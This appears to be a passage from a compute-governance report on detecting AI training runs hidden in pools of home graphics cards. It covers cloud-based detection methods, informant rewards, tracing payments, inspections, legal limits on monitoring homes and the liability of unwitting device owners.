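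Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to catch customers who divide a training run among accounts or cloud companies. It rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can train frontier models.
2. Each company records the size, speed, duration and network traffic of its customers' jobs.
3. Each verifies its customers' identities.
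4. The companies report large jobs to one another or to a regulator.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The method first marks an individual job as possible training if its number of operations, operations per second or bandwidth between machines exceeds the limit set for that measure. The limit on operations is well below the legal threshold because several jobs may belong to one training run. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26.

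The method then adds up a customer's marked jobs, combining those that follow one another and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. The customer is due for inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold or the combined speed is too high. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date.

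Seferis and Fist argue for the method but don't test it on real cloud records. They reason that a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the operations that training requires. They accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, which is tolerable when only a few companies can afford frontier training. They acknowledge that the method would fail if parallel jobs could train a model together while exchanging almost no data.

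Without a cloud provider, the first four assumptions fail. A home pool has 35,000 owners instead of ten companies. Only the owners and the coordinator could record the jobs, no independent party verifies who is behind them, and nobody reports them. The limits wouldn't help either, since each card's share of a 10^25 FLOP run is about 1/3,500 of the 10^24 FLOP limit. The fifth assumption still holds, because a hidden developer also wants to finish before the model is out of date.

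A marketplace could supply the missing records for the pools it runs, because its operator can verify customers, keep billing data and report large orders. The method could therefore work for a hidden-purpose pool if marketplaces had the same duties as cloud companies, but not for a concealed pool whose members join without a marketplace. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that customer checks and monitoring were developing too slowly even for ordinary cloud companies.

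### Rewards for informants

A pool has many insiders, and any of them could report it. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply the same model to illegal exports of AI chips. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the bill had passed the Senate by May 2026. The paper recommends a similar programme for undeclared training runs.

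The chance of a report grows quickly with the number of people who know about the pool. If one member in 1,000 would report a concealed pool, a pool of 35,000 would have about 35 informants, while a pool of 350 would have about a 30% chance of having at least one. Members who join out of conviction may be less willing to report than ordinary employees, and a coordinator can choose members for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but they call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number of accomplices and their continued loyalty.

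What an informant can prove depends on the kind of pool. A member of a concealed pool knows its purpose and may have messages, software and the coordinator's address. A member of a hidden-purpose pool can describe the software and the payments, but perhaps only the operator's staff or the customer's employees know what the work is for. Device owners in an unwitting pool don't know about it, so the informants would have to be people who wrote, distributed or were paid to bundle the software.

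Rewards also have practical weaknesses. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, so an SEC-style reward would be at most $300,000 per penalty. If the coordinator has no money or lives abroad, the authorities may collect nothing, which would leave no money for a reward. Existing law mostly protects people who learn about wrongdoing through their work, which might not include someone who lends a graphics card. Rewards can also attract poor reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than half of them from two people.

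### Following the money

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* expects investigators to find hidden training by tracing purchases of chips, buildings and labour, which would cost millions or billions of dollars. It compares this to banks looking for customers who split large transactions to avoid reporting rules. A home pool leaves much less spending to trace, because its members have already bought the cards and pay for the electricity, and the coordinator may need only a few servers.

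The best financial evidence comes from pools that pay their members. At the $1.23 a day that Mac owners earned on Darkbloom, each member would receive $123 over 100 days. No bank would investigate one payment of that size, but 35,000 people would receive money from the same source. An investigator who identified a few members could ask a bank or payment company who had paid them, then find the other recipients and perhaps the coordinator.

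If the pool's software came bundled with other programs, payments may link the coordinator to the companies that distributed it. A concealed pool of unpaid members leaves the least evidence, perhaps a server bill and a web domain. These could still identify the coordinator, but an investigator would first need to know which server or domain to look for.

### Inspections

Inspectors learn most from the coordinator's servers, where they may find the membership list, the logs and the model. A member's computer can lead them there, since it may hold the addresses it contacts, along with the pool's software, a credential and part of the model. Identifying one home through an informant can therefore help investigators more than having a detector flag thousands.

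Arms control offers a model for short-notice inspections, known as *challenge inspections*. Under their nuclear treaty, the United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 on-site inspections a year, at military bases that both governments had declared. Finding an undeclared pool this way would mean visiting homes at random. Inspectors would need roughly 8,600 visits to be fairly sure of finding one member of a 35,000-card pool, which would take almost 480 years at 18 visits a year.

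Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors start with the least intrusive step when the evidence is unclear. They would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious activity more closely, and then seek direct access to code and data only if doubts remained. In an emergency, they could demand that the computers be switched off while they investigated. For a home pool, the first steps would be a letter to the coordinator and a request for logs. A coordinator who runs the central server could pause the pool by handing out no more work. If members coordinate the work among themselves, there may be nobody who can stop the pool.

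*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that a well-funded developer could pass existing legal thresholds by spreading data-centre chips over many unregistered sites, and rates ways to prevent this. The ratings are the author's judgement and concern clusters of data-centre chips, not home devices. The table's last column describes how each measure would apply to a pool of home devices.

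| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | For a pool of home devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | Would slow down every household |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | Works mainly when the coordinator's address is known |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | No effect if gaming cards are exempt |
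| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | More insiders, but each may know less |
| Registration of clusters with a lot of memory | Medium | Medium | Low | No effect, because gaming cards use a different type of memory |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Need a lead and, in most homes, a warrant |

The paper recommends the last four and rejects the first two. It argues for informants partly because installing and maintaining hardware at hundreds of sites requires staff. Home pools don't need such staff, because the owners look after their own machines.

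### Legal limits on monitoring homes

Courts protect homes more strongly than business premises. In 1992, US federal agents pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's house in Oregon to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that this was a search and required a warrant. The same reasoning would apply to a government that scanned houses for heat from graphics cards. The agents had also relied on informants and electricity bills, and the Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether that evidence was enough without the thermal images.

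Detailed electricity data has some legal protection too. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that the city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when its smart meters recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people did at home. The court allowed the practice because the city used the data to run the electricity grid, but warned that shorter intervals or easier police access might change the result. Metering homes often enough to recognise training would therefore be much harder to justify legally.

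The law on internet records is less settled. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's past locations, even though the phone company held the records. American courts have mostly declined to extend this protection to IP addresses, but Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that police need a judge's permission to obtain one. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 and 2020 that governments may not make providers keep everyone's traffic records to fight crime, though it allows temporary exceptions when national security faces a serious threat. A permanent programme that screened every home's flow records for AI training would be hard to reconcile with those rulings.

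Random home inspections are possible but need a legal basis. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a case about housing inspections in San Francisco, the Supreme Court ruled that an inspector needs a warrant if the resident refuses entry. A judge can issue one based on conditions in the whole area, without evidence against that particular home. That standard worked for building safety, where every home in an area can have the same faults. An inspectorate would struggle to make the same argument about a pool that includes one home in 3,000.

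Under a narrower power in EU competition law, the Commission can search the home of a company's director or employee if it reasonably suspects that relevant business records are there and a national judge has approved the search. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models let the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model, but not enter homes. For now, European investigators would have to rely on other laws, such as those against computer crime, to search a coordinator's home.

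These limits apply mainly to governments. A security company can scan its customers' computers with their consent, and an owner can invite an inspector in. Both methods are most useful when owners don't know their devices are part of a pool. For a concealed pool, investigators usually need enough evidence for a warrant, and an informant's report is one of the better ways to get that evidence.

### Who is liable when owners did not know

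In cases of secret mining, American authorities have pursued the people who put the software on the devices. New Jersey took action against ESEA, not its subscribers. In 2015, the state and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with the developer of Prized, a phone app that promised rewards for playing games but secretly mined cryptocurrency. The penalty was $50,000, most of which the authorities suspended. When the US charged the alleged administrator of the 911 S5 proxy network in 2024, the FBI published instructions to help owners find and remove the software.

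The person who installs the software can be liable even if the pool is lawful. David McOwen, a computer technician at a state college in Georgia, installed client software on the college's computers for distributed.net, an open volunteer project that tested encryption keys. Prosecutors charged him with computer trespass against the college, and the case ended in 2002 with a year's probation, $2,100 in restitution and 80 hours of community service.

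Consent hidden in terms of use may not protect a company. In 2009, the FTC accused the retailer Sears of deceiving customers who had installed its tracking software, because Sears explained the full extent of the tracking only deep in a long licence agreement. A company that mentioned pooled computing only in such a document could face a similar complaint, and regulators could treat its users as unwitting even though they had accepted the terms.

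An owner who didn't know about a pool would rarely have committed a crime, since most serious offences require knowledge or intent. The duties in the AI Act and SB 53 also apply to a model's developer, not to someone whose graphics card did a small part of the work. Careless owners can still face civil liability. In a 2010 German case, someone had used a man's unsecured Wi-Fi to share music while he was on holiday. The Federal Court of Justice ruled that he didn't owe damages but could be ordered to secure the connection. German lawmakers later reduced this kind of liability.

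Members of a hidden-purpose pool are in a less certain legal position because they chose to take part but may not have known that the work was illegal. American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A member who joined a secretive group, received unusually high payments and was told not to ask questions might meet that test, but a gamer who rented out a graphics card through a well-known marketplace would be unlikely to.

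An investigator or internet provider could warn owners that their devices are in a pool and explain how to leave. Owners who didn't know could then remove the software, and those who carried on after a clear warning could no longer say they didn't know. However, the warning would also alert the coordinator of a concealed pool.
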